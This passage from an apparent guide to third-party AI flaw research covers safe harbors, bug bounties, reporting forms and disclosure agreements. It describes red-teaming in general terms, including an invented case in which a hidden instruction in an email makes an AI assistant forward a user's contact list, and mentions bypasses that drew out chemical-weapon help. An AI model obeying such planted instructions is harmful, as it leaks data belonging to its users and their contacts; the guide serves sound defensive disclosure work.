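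Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full. Perlmutter accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters but thought that Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it. She found that the harms the petitioners described came from companies' control over their own online platforms, not from section 1201. If a company bans a researcher for breaking its terms, an exemption from a copyright rule won't restore the account. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the government on such policy, took a different view.

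When it refused the exemption, the Copyright Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A researcher who receives a legal threat over these techniques can now cite the Office's analysis. However, Security Magazine cautions that other techniques may still be legally risky, and the Office's interpretation gives researchers less certainty than an exemption would.

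In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that, for the next cycle, it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue. *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due by 7 December 2026, opponents' comments by 22 February 2027, and replies by 22 March. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The deadline for proposing a class passed in August 2026, so anyone who wants AI research covered before 2030 needs one of the ten classes to be broad enough to include it.

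### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers could remove much of the risk by making two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the developer's disclosure rules. The other is a technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account from closure. A researcher needs both, because a company that keeps its promise not to sue could still close the account.

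Under the legal commitment, a developer declares the research authorized under the CFAA and waives claims under section 1201 and any conflicting terms of service. It also promises to confirm that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else takes legal action. The protection covers any behaviour that the usage policy normally prohibits, including hate speech and misinformation. Researchers must test only the systems in scope, report what they find promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they find other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

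According to Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company must not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Otherwise, a researcher who has embarrassed a company would depend on that company's opinion of their motives. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that discretion in 2024.

The technical commitment is harder to carry out because the developer must distinguish researchers from people with bad intentions, often before anyone has written a report. Longpre and colleagues propose two mechanisms.

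In the first approach, the developer lets trusted universities or non-profits approve their own researchers in advance. Each organisation gets identifiable keys to the model, so the developer can trace the researchers' requests, and is responsible for any misuse of its keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Because a developer may choose only a few partners and leave out its critics, Longpre and colleagues want a US government research programme to help choose the partners.

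The alternative is to let researchers appeal after a suspension. The developer publishes its criteria, answers within a set time, explains its decisions and restores accounts that it shouldn't have closed. Ideally, somebody independent reviews the process. This requires less of the developer and is open to researchers without university backing, but they may lose weeks of work while waiting. If the developer is about to change or withdraw the model being studied, a successful appeal may come too late.

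Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Longpre and colleagues also credit Cohere with permitting deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that Cohere made no explicit legal promise.

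### HackerOne's 2026 terms

Standard wording spares each developer from drafting its own promise of legal protection and each researcher from hiring a lawyer to interpret it. HackerOne (2026) introduced such wording, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026. Its customers can adopt it with or without HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research.

The definition of good-faith research is broader than the Justice Department's. It covers people who test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which includes both jailbreaks and biased hiring models. It also omits the word "solely", so it more clearly covers a doctoral student who wants a publication as well as a safer model. Like the federal definition, it requires researchers to try to avoid harm and to use the results primarily for security or safety.

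HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is short enough to go through clause by clause.

| Clause | What the company promises or requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | It treats good-faith AI research as authorized | This covers only AI systems that it owns or controls |
| Reporting | The researcher must report the work to the company while its programme is active | A researcher who publishes without reporting has no clear protection |
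| Terms of service | It lifts terms and usage rules that would interfere with the research, "on a limited basis" | It does not promise to keep the account open or restore it |
| Legal action | It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections | Other companies can still sue, and prosecutors can still act |
| Support | If someone else brings legal action, it will take steps to make the researcher's good faith known | The researcher has to ask, and the company need only share what it has |
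| Bad conduct | Examples include demanding payment for findings, taking sensitive data unnecessarily and copying the system to build a competitor | These are only things that "may be inconsistent" with good faith |
| Other people's systems | It cannot authorize research on them | The researcher needs permission from each owner |
| Borderline cases | The researcher should ask before doing anything doubtful | The company has no deadline for answering |

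Because an offence under the CFAA depends on a lack of authorization, the advance permission in a company's authorization clause weakens a prosecutor's case as well as the company's own. The promise about technical protections similarly weakens both kinds of case under section 1201.

The statement does not include a technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers from account bans, and it gives them no way to appeal one. A researcher could argue that a company has no grounds for a ban once it has lifted the rule the researcher broke, but companies often reserve the right to close accounts for other reasons.

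HackerOne's guidance to companies includes two further protections that are not in the statement itself. *Safe Harbor* advises that an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it may not remove protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. Both rules would be better in the statement, because a researcher in a dispute will want to cite the organisation's own words.

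Adopting the safe harbor also does not change the programme's scope. A company could display the badge while listing only its website as open to testing, so a researcher should check that the programme lists the model itself and doesn't exclude jailbreaks or other content problems.

### Which developers offer comparable terms

HackerOne named no adopters when it launched its AI safe harbor, although it listed Anthropic among its customers. New programmes get the older security safe harbor by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's public bounty terms, dated 7 May 2026, the AI safe harbor field is empty. This doesn't show that Anthropic refused the AI version, but it leaves researchers with no AI safe harbor to rely on.

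Anthropic's wording is narrower than HackerOne's. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it qualifies the promise with "in our sole determination", so it keeps the discretion that Longpre and colleagues objected to two years earlier. The bounty terms put jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope, and Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy excludes red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. In both, the company still invites people to email it about jailbreaks. A researcher who does so sends Anthropic evidence of conduct that the safe harbor doesn't clearly cover.

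The researcher must also keep a vulnerability private until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may disclose it. Anthropic describes this as coordination over timing and says it supports the right to publish. But the safe harbor depends on following the rules, so a researcher who gets no answer and publishes anyway could lose its protection. The terms are more generous when the bounty policy changes, because the old version still governs vulnerabilities that a researcher has already disclosed.

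Anthropic welcomes some model testing through a separate channel, its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which seeks universal jailbreaks that defeat its strongest filters. In 2025 the programme paid up to $25,000 for a verified jailbreak and took participants by application, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). The institute found no comparable bounty at DeepSeek, while Meta restricted its programmes to privacy and security issues.

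OpenAI has come closest to the 2024 proposal, at least in its stated policies. In addition to its extended safe harbor, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty in March for safety and abuse risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It also commissions tests from a network of outside researchers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI chooses these researchers and decides what they work on, so the network doesn't help someone outside it who finds a flaw by accident.

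### Where a developer's promise ends

A developer can waive only its own legal claims. Suppose a researcher tests a shop's customer-service bot and the bot reveals a customer's address. The shop owns the bot, a second company supplies the model, and a third may store the customer records. A safe harbor from the model's developer leaves the other two free to sue, and the customer may have a privacy claim. The researcher needs at least the shop's permission and should use invented customer records wherever possible.

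GitHub reduces this risk, although it can't remove it. Before sharing any of a report's substance with an affected third party, GitHub tells the researcher and gets a commitment that the third party won't take legal action against them. It shares the researcher's name or contact details only with their written permission. An AI developer that passes reports to its suppliers and customers could easily adopt the same rules.

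A promise based on US law may also give researchers little protection abroad. Longpre and colleagues wrote their model commitments around American statutes. A researcher in London who tests a model on a server in California may have to consider the law in both places. Parliament passed the UK's Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a defence for good-faith research. Portugal exempted some security research from its cybercrime law in 2025. The developer's authorization helps wherever the offence depends on acting without permission, but a researcher should get it from the company that operates the service in their own country.

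A company's permission can't make illegal material lawful. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material. A researcher who suspects that an image generator will produce it can't lawfully check by prompting for it, because a successful test would create illegal material. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain content can be illegal in some places, even to test its safeguards.

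US federal law requires prosecutors to prove that the accused knowingly possessed child sexual abuse images, although people sometimes call possession a strict-liability offence. A good motive is no defence. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Larry Matthews, a journalist who said that he had traded such images while researching a story. The statute has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. The defence fails if the person lets anyone except law enforcement see the images, so a researcher who sent one to the developer as proof would lose it. American courts have not yet settled how far these laws apply to entirely artificial images.

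A model's ability to produce child sexual abuse material is the one kind of AI flaw for which the usual advice to reproduce the problem and attach evidence is dangerous. A researcher who gets such an image by accident should stop testing, avoid copying or forwarding it, and immediately get legal advice about reporting and destroying it. Only organisations with explicit legal authority should test for this flaw deliberately. In November 2025 the UK government proposed a law allowing approved developers and child-protection groups to check whether models can produce this material. Longpre and colleagues also recommend clear government rules for testing illegal content, and note that reliable protection from prosecution may require legislation.

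### European promises and American state laws

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) includes some provisions that American safe harbors lack. Developers sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models, which may pose systemic risks, promise to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to keep checking the model after its release. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results. The promise not to retaliate technically should rule out closing an evaluator's account as punishment.

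In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The developer selects the evaluators using its own published criteria, so the promise is closer to a well-protected access programme than to a safe harbor for anybody with an account. The promise also doesn't bind developers that haven't signed it.

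American states have mostly regulated AI developers without addressing researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures from seven states on the most advanced AI models. Four were already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offence or liability for researchers, but none gives them a safe harbor.

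Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, is mainly concerned about people who use an AI model to test other systems. A typical measure requires large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks that involve their models. Several measures define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an ordinary security test would cause. But developers have to guard against the capability long before anyone causes such damage. Refusing a request is safer for them when it looks like hacking and they can't tell who authorized it.

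Disclose.io says this effect is an inference and that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. If the inference is right, bans like the one log4j reported would become more common, but the cause of that ban is unknown.

Connecticut's law has the most helpful wording. It defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, or access beyond what was granted, that damages the integrity or availability of data or a system, so a test the owner has approved isn't a cyberattack. But the law doesn't oblige the developer to treat the tester fairly. A developer that blocks an approved test by mistake is free to leave it blocked.

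### The objection that safe harbors shelter misuse

Developers have good reason to be wary of these promises, because anyone who wants help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher. In 2026 Anthropic blocked several users whose work resembled research on biological weapons, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can have a legitimate medical purpose, and Anthropic could not tell whether the users meant well.

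Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people do. They draw on an earlier proposal for research on social media platforms, under which researchers claim the safe harbor afterwards and must show that they followed the published rules. Someone who kept a working weapon recipe, stole data or never reported the flaw would fail that test. The company could still sue them and the police could still investigate, so on this view a safe harbor gives criminals no new protection.

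The reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence months later. It is less convincing for account closures, because a developer closes an account to stop harm that may be happening now and can't wait to see whether the user sends a report. If the user is copying instructions for a pathogen, a fair review next month would come too late to prevent the harm. The technical safe harbor therefore needs either vouching in advance or a quick appeal. A developer could reasonably require vouching for the most dangerous subjects and rely on appeals for everything else.

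The people whom Anthropic blocked had concealed where they were and what they were working on, and one had used an automatically generated account. Honest testers can identify themselves. Anthropic's bug bounty already requires participants to register with an email address issued through HackerOne and to add their username to each request, so its staff can recognise the traffic. The bounty covers ordinary security flaws, but the same method would work for jailbreaks.

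Until more developers offer something similar, researchers have to document their own good faith. Before testing, they should save a dated copy of the policy and ask the developer in writing about anything unclear. During the test, it helps to keep a log and to stop once they have enough evidence to establish the flaw. They should also export their data while the account still works. If the developer closes the account, they should appeal through the official form rather than open a second one, which could break the rules again and weaken the appeal. Kiến Thức found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accept appeals in some form but haven't published a common deadline for deciding them.

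## Writing the report and choosing where to send it

The person who opens a report at the developer has never seen the behaviour the tester logged and may have dozens of other reports waiting. They need to reproduce the behaviour, decide how much it matters and find the team that can change the product. A good report makes each of these tasks easier, but it also has to reach a company that accepts reports of that kind, and many don't.

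### What to put in the report

In an invented example, an AI assistant reads and answers its user's email. A tester opens two accounts, fills one with made-up contacts, and sends it a message with a hidden instruction to forward the contact list. The assistant forwards the list in 14 of 50 attempts.

| Item | What to write | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact name, with any number or date in it | The version that the settings page showed on the day |
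| Access route | Website, app, programming interface or another company's product | The maker's web app, on a paid account |
| Settings | Modes, connected tools, memory, any instructions added by the user, and country | Email tool on, memory off, account registered in the UK |
| Steps | Every action in order, with the exact text | The full hidden message, and how to send it from one test account to another |
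| Results | Attempts, failures, dates, and what counted as a failure | 14 failures in 50 attempts over two days; a failure means that the list left the inbox |
| Transcripts | Every run, with session numbers so that the developer can find its own logs | All 50, including the 36 in which nothing happened |
| Rule broken | The policy or stated purpose, and what the system should have done | The assistant should treat an email as something to read, never as a command |
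| Who could be harmed | The people affected, and roughly how many | Anyone whose assistant reads mail from strangers, and everyone in their contacts |
| Publicity | What is already public, who else knows, and any plan to publish | Not public; nobody else knows; the tester hopes to publish after a repair |

Reporters often give too little detail in the first three rows, partly because the forms don't ask for it. During the research for the FLARE-AI reporting form, developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name is seldom enough. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. A developer may need all of these details to find the fault, and may also need the user's location because different laws may apply. Most existing forms ask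 only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

The last row is also easy to forget. Organisations that receive reports said they badly need to know whether a flaw is already public, because that affects which reports they handle first. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's collect this information.

A report should describe the harm to individuals and to society separately. Academic researchers told the FLARE-AI team that flattery or subtle misinformation may look minor in one conversation but become severe across a population, so the team's form has a severity rating for each. Someone reporting by email can describe each in a sentence.

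Some wording can also hurt the reporter. The FLARE-AI team changed a heading from "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" after hearing that the original sounded as if the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. Writing that the assistant's behaviour appears to break a rule is safer than writing "I violated your usage policy to show this", especially where the safe harbor is vague.

Developers also have requirements for reports. Anthropic asks bounty hunters to submit one vulnerability per report, unless they need several to show the effect, and to include a working demonstration. It may close theoretical reports that an AI wrote. Piao and colleagues found two companies with rules about researchers' use of AI, one of which requires researchers to disclose that use in the report. They also found three companies that want reporters to suggest a remedy.

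A report should include the full text of the attack, because the developer can't reproduce the flaw without it, but the reporter should send it only through a closed channel. The report rarely needs to include the model's dangerous answers in full. When Barton-Cooper reported a bypass that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he redacted the evidence. A report should never include images of child sexual abuse, for the legal reasons given earlier.

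### A flaw that appears in 14 of 50 runs

The tester's best estimate of the failure rate is 14/50, or 28%. Another 50 attempts would probably give a somewhat different number, so the report should include a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. With x failures in n attempts and p = x/n, its limits are

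(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here p = 0.28 and n = 50. The centre works out at 0.296 and the margin at 0.121, so the interval runs from about 17% to 42%. A careful report would say "14 failures in 50 attempts (28%, 95% interval 17% to 42%)".

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but is badly wrong when there are no failures. If the developer changes something, runs the test 50 times and sees no failures, the simple formula gives an interval of exactly zero, which implies that the flaw is certainly gone. The Wilson interval runs from zero up to 7%.

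Both formulas account only for chance variation. They assume that the attempts were independent and made under the same conditions, so the tester should start a new conversation each time and note any change of model version. They also assume that the tester didn't use these results to choose the prompt. If someone tries twenty wordings and reports the one that did best, the rate will tend to be too high. The tester should choose the wording first and then calculate the rate from a new set of attempts.

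The rate can decide whether a report qualifies for payment. In March 2026, OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, but the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The email assistant failed in 14 of 50 attempts, well below that threshold. If the true rate were 50%, a tester would see 14 or fewer failures in only about one of every 770 such 50-attempt tests.

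The rule is harder to apply near the 50% threshold. A tester who sees 30 failures in 50 attempts has a failure rate of 60%, but the confidence interval runs from 46% to 72%, so the true rate could be below 50%. The whole interval is above 50% only if at least 32 of the 50 attempts fail. OpenAI's announcement doesn't set a number of attempts or mention uncertainty, so it is sensible to run at least 50 and include them all in the report.

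The threshold is practical because it lets staff check reports quickly. If a flaw appears in half of all attempts, staff who try five times have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once, so they can confirm a report in minutes. A company that promised to pay for much rarer behaviours would have to spend far longer checking every false report.

The threshold is a poor measure of danger, though. If the attack works 28% of the time, an attacker who sends the hidden message to 1,000 people with the assistant could expect to get about 280 contact lists. An attacker who sends it to the same person three times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

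The tester can still look for a wording that works more reliably, using only their own test accounts as victims. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* lists this restriction among the rules. OpenAI also considers flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, but it decides case by case and might not make an exception for a hijack that misses the threshold. A report can still lead to a repair even if it earns no money.

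### FLARE-AI and the twelve forms

A tester who wants to report the same flaw to several organisations has to fill in several different forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers and 14 were academic researchers. Some security researchers also used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found.

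The 12 systems' forms vary widely in length. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has four required fields, while the form at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. Counting optional fields, the forms range from 7 fields at OpenAI to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A longer form doesn't always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's 7 fields cover 11 of the kinds the researchers looked for, while the AI Incident Database's 19 fields cover 9.

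Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Anthropic may have stopped allowing them since the researchers looked at its form in July 2025, because its bounty terms of May 2026 require participants to use a HackerOne email address. Anonymity protects reporters who fear retaliation, but the developer can't ask them questions or agree on a publication date with them. Eight of the systems share reports or coordinate with other organisations, and nine have a route to publication.

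FLARE-AI's own form has six required fields and as many as 30 in total. It opens with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer is yes, the form shows guidance on the right authorities and blocks the ordinary submission. The other two, about existing harm and possible malicious use, sort everything else into four types:

| | Someone with bad intent could use it | No malicious use is likely |
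|---|---|---|
| It has already caused harm | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| It has not yet caused harm | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The email assistant's flaw is a vulnerability because an attacker could use it and so far only test accounts have lost anything. The later questions depend on the type, so someone reporting a chatbot's harmful flattery doesn't have to guess at an attacker's methods.

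The reporter can download the finished report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. Or they can choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI will send the report by email or directly to the recipient's software. It suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, such as the developer of a model named in the report. The report also comes in a machine-readable format, so a recipient that uses different categories can convert it instead of retyping it.

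Nobody has yet measured whether any of this works better than what it replaces. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether people report more flaws, recipients sort them faster, and organisations coordinate better. After sessions with security researchers, the team fixed confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options, but the sessions didn't compare FLARE-AI with another form. Most of the organisations the team consulted were North American or European.

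An easier form could slow recipients down. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompt, might flood the system. One-click delivery to a dozen developers would multiply the work of sorting them. Whether the benefit outweighs this extra work depends on how well recipients can recognise duplicates. The team has so far tested only how reports are written.

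### How many AI companies accept reports

A reporter also needs a company that will read the report. Piao and colleagues started from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and identified 264 companies. These included developers of large models, makers of AI applications and sellers of machine-learning tools, but not companies that had only added a chatbot to their website. For each company, the researchers looked for a reporting channel in the standard security file that websites can publish, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches, and then checked the company's own site.

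The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Some may have one that the researchers missed, but a reporter would probably miss it too. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and most of the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Developers of generative models did best: 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel. Among sellers of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

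Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies that mentioned AI put each kind of flaw in or out of scope. Their percentages aren't all consistent, so the table is based on their counts.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted | Percentages given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% | 71% |
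| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% | 45% in the introduction, 42% in the results |
| Safeguard bypass | 3 | 8 | 27% | 27% throughout |
| Hallucination (false statements made up by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% | 17% in the introduction, 14% in the results |

The abstract gives no acceptance rates and says only that companies most commonly exclude bypasses and hallucinations. That is true as a share of mentions, but by raw count companies excluded harmful output more often than either. The 17% acceptance rate for hallucination could come from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions. None of these discrepancies changes the ranking, but with so few mentions, one company's decision would move the hallucination rate by 14 points.

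These percentages also cover only the few policies that mention each flaw, so they don't describe the whole AI industry. The 27% for bypasses, for example, is three of 11 policies. The figure for harmful output probably also makes the companies look better than they are, because the category combines harmful text with "insecure output", which can be an ordinary security bug in how software handles a model's answer. Piao and colleagues found that only 5% of all companies accept reports about discrimination, toxicity or misinformation, although these account for 41% of the publicly reported incidents they studied.

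Policies that mention AI are better in other ways. About 67% include a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the policies that don't mention AI, and 65% commit to response times, compared with 31%. Larger companies with experienced security teams are more likely both to mention AI and to treat researchers well, so these differences don't show that one leads to the other. Piao and colleagues also didn't test whether companies met their published response times.

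A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no rule on them but had fixed one that let a prompt injection run commands on a user's computer. So someone reporting a leak or a hijack should use the ordinary security channel and describe the result in security terms. "An email from a stranger can steal the contact list" is much more likely to be accepted than "the model is vulnerable to manipulation".

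The researchers tracked policy changes only up to August 2025, before OpenAI and Google opened their newer AI programmes. Their figures are a reasonable guide to the hundreds of smaller companies, but anyone reporting a flaw to one of the largest developers is better off reading its current terms.

### The channels at five developers

Most large developers handle problems with what a model says quite differently from ordinary security flaws. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic draw mainly on the companies' own pages from 2026, and the rows for Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) draw mainly on Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026).

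| Channel | What it accepts | Pay | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacks, harmful acts by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways round account bans; no jailbreaks | Yes | The launch announcement sets no terms |
| OpenAI, private campaigns | Bypasses for particular harms, such as biological weapons; by application, at certain times | Yes | An NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
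| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal bypasses that yield detailed biological threat information; by application, all year | Up to $35,000 | An NDA covers even repaired bypasses |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Bypasses that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5; open to anyone | No | No NDA; publication once the timing is agreed |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code; bypasses go to a separate email address | For security flaws | No publication before written confirmation |
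| Google, AI reward programme | Attacks on a victim's account or data, and theft of models; no bypasses | Up to $20,000 in its main products | Has a route to publication |
| Meta | Conventional security and privacy flaws; no bypasses | For security flaws | No bypass channel to set terms for |
| SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws; model problems go to an email address | For security flaws | None stated for the email address |

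These terms can change a lot, as OpenAI's have. An earlier version of its Bugcrowd page barred reporters from submitting any model problem there and directed them to a feedback form. People now submit AI safety reports through Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and one OpenAI team can move reports between the safety and security programmes. A reporter who picks the wrong programme should therefore lose little.

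Anthropic's biology programme suits a specialist better than someone who has found a bypass by chance. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its newest model and filters, and a set of harmful biology questions to try to make it answer. Participants therefore have a clear target and a place where testing is clearly allowed. Getting dangerous chemistry information from the public product is outside the programme's focus.

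Such a person can write to Anthropic's separate address for bypasses without applying for anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that an outsider with a weapons-related bypass has nowhere safe to report it directly. But they have reason to doubt that an address is enough. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal bypass and included redacted evidence of step-by-step help with a highly destructive chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but its policy doesn't make clear whether that includes bypasses sent by email.

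The most obvious reason a company would ignore such a report is understaffing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might also worry that a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence. They cite legal scholars who have warned about this incentive since 2024, but they have no evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence. Ignoring a report is a weak defence anyway, because the reporter has a dated copy of the email.

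### The argument over non-disclosure agreements

The programmes that pay for the most dangerous bypasses also have the strictest secrecy rules. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may reveal that it exists and that they take part. They need permission to reveal any bypass, even a repaired one, or details of the filters, the questions or the other participants. The published terms give no end date for this restriction, while Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever participants submit.

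Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that agreements like this undo what coordinated disclosure achieved. Under the older practice, a researcher stayed silent for a few months and could meanwhile warn others who were affected. The new agreements may require silence indefinitely, and it is unclear whether a researcher may tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. As a result, the public and policymakers can't learn how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, possibly without being paid.

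Bounty platforms can impose secrecy without a separate agreement. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a company can switch off disclosure for its programme. The researcher may then ask to publish, but silence from the company counts as a refusal. This applies even to reports that the company has marked as not applicable. It is hard to see whom that protects, since publishing a report of a non-existent flaw gives an attacker nothing, and the public loses a warning if the company has wrongly dismissed a real one.

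The second complaint is about how companies grade reports. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale set by an internal rubric, and judges how much harmful information is enough by its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI's biology programme also grades against a rubric that participants can't see. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to grade a successful attack too low, and researchers can't show that it did so without seeing the rubric. Gleave reports that developers dispute how severe a finding is and don't guarantee to act on it, even when it comes from FAR.AI.

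This evidence comes from two people with direct experience, one of whom was ignored by a developer. It can't establish how often developers downgrade reports, and the secrecy makes that hard for anyone to measure. Anthropic's own terms do, however, support their description of how the agreements are worded.

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main one, that an attacker could use a published bypass before the developer repairs it. Another is that participants have often seen things that aren't public. In 2024, Anthropic gave bounty hunters access to an unreleased safety system, and in 2025 it ran a similar test of unreleased filters. Describing those filters could have helped attackers prepare for the launch. The test questions also need protection, since a developer that trained its model to refuse exactly those questions would learn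 little from asking them again.

A bypass can be worth keeping confidential for a while even after a developer fixes it, because it may work on another company's model or a small change may make it work again. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber bypasses, published in July 2026, counts a technique as less severe if attackers would struggle to obtain it, including when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. By that reasoning, publishing a bypass makes it more dangerous.

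These reasons justify withholding the prompts, the dangerous answers, the questions and the design of unreleased filters, but not the fact that somebody found a universal bypass in March and the company repaired it in May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would require researchers to keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let them describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Such agreements would protect nearly everything developers have good reason to keep secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to manage them.

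Companies can also compromise on the demand for published rubrics. Because an attacker might learn from a very detailed rubric for biological weapons which information matters most, a company can publish the test for success without the answers. Anthropic did this for an early bounty programme that tested a prototype of its filters. The invited participants received ten forbidden questions, and a bypass counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. An independent expert could use a rule like that to check a disputed result.

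### Anthropic's programme without an NDA

Anthropic already runs a more open channel, though an unpaid one, for reports of ways to bypass a model's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. It opened this HackerOne programme in July, when Claude Fable 5 became available again, as Quartz (2026) reported. The US government had reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch over an alleged bypass of this kind. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers.

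Barton-Cooper and Gleave think pressure from the government explains why Anthropic is so much more open about cyberattacks than about biology. That may be right, but the two fields also differ. Security researchers have published flaws for decades, and defenders use their reports to repair systems. A published method for getting biological weapons advice would give defenders much less to repair. This supports keeping biological details secret for longer, but it doesn't explain why biology researchers aren't allowed to say that a bypass existed, even after it has been repaired.

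The draft severity scale that Anthropic published alongside the programme partly addresses the complaint about unseen rubrics, since outsiders can now see and criticise the company's criteria. However, the scale covers only cyber bypasses, for which Anthropic pays nothing. The rubric the company uses to decide payments of up to $35,000 is still internal.

Someone who already has a bypass should read a paid programme's confidentiality terms before applying, and ask in writing whether those terms would cover a finding made before joining. If the answer is yes or unclear, and the reporter wants to warn other developers or publish later, an open channel is the better choice, even though they may lose the bounty. They should keep a dated copy of what they sent.

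If a small company built the email assistant on another developer's model, the report should go to the company first, because it can cut off the assistant's access to the contact list that day. The tester should also ask which model the assistant uses and whether the company will forward the report. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward relevant reports or name the AI services they depend on, so that the reporter can contact the model's developer directly.

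## When one flaw affects several developers

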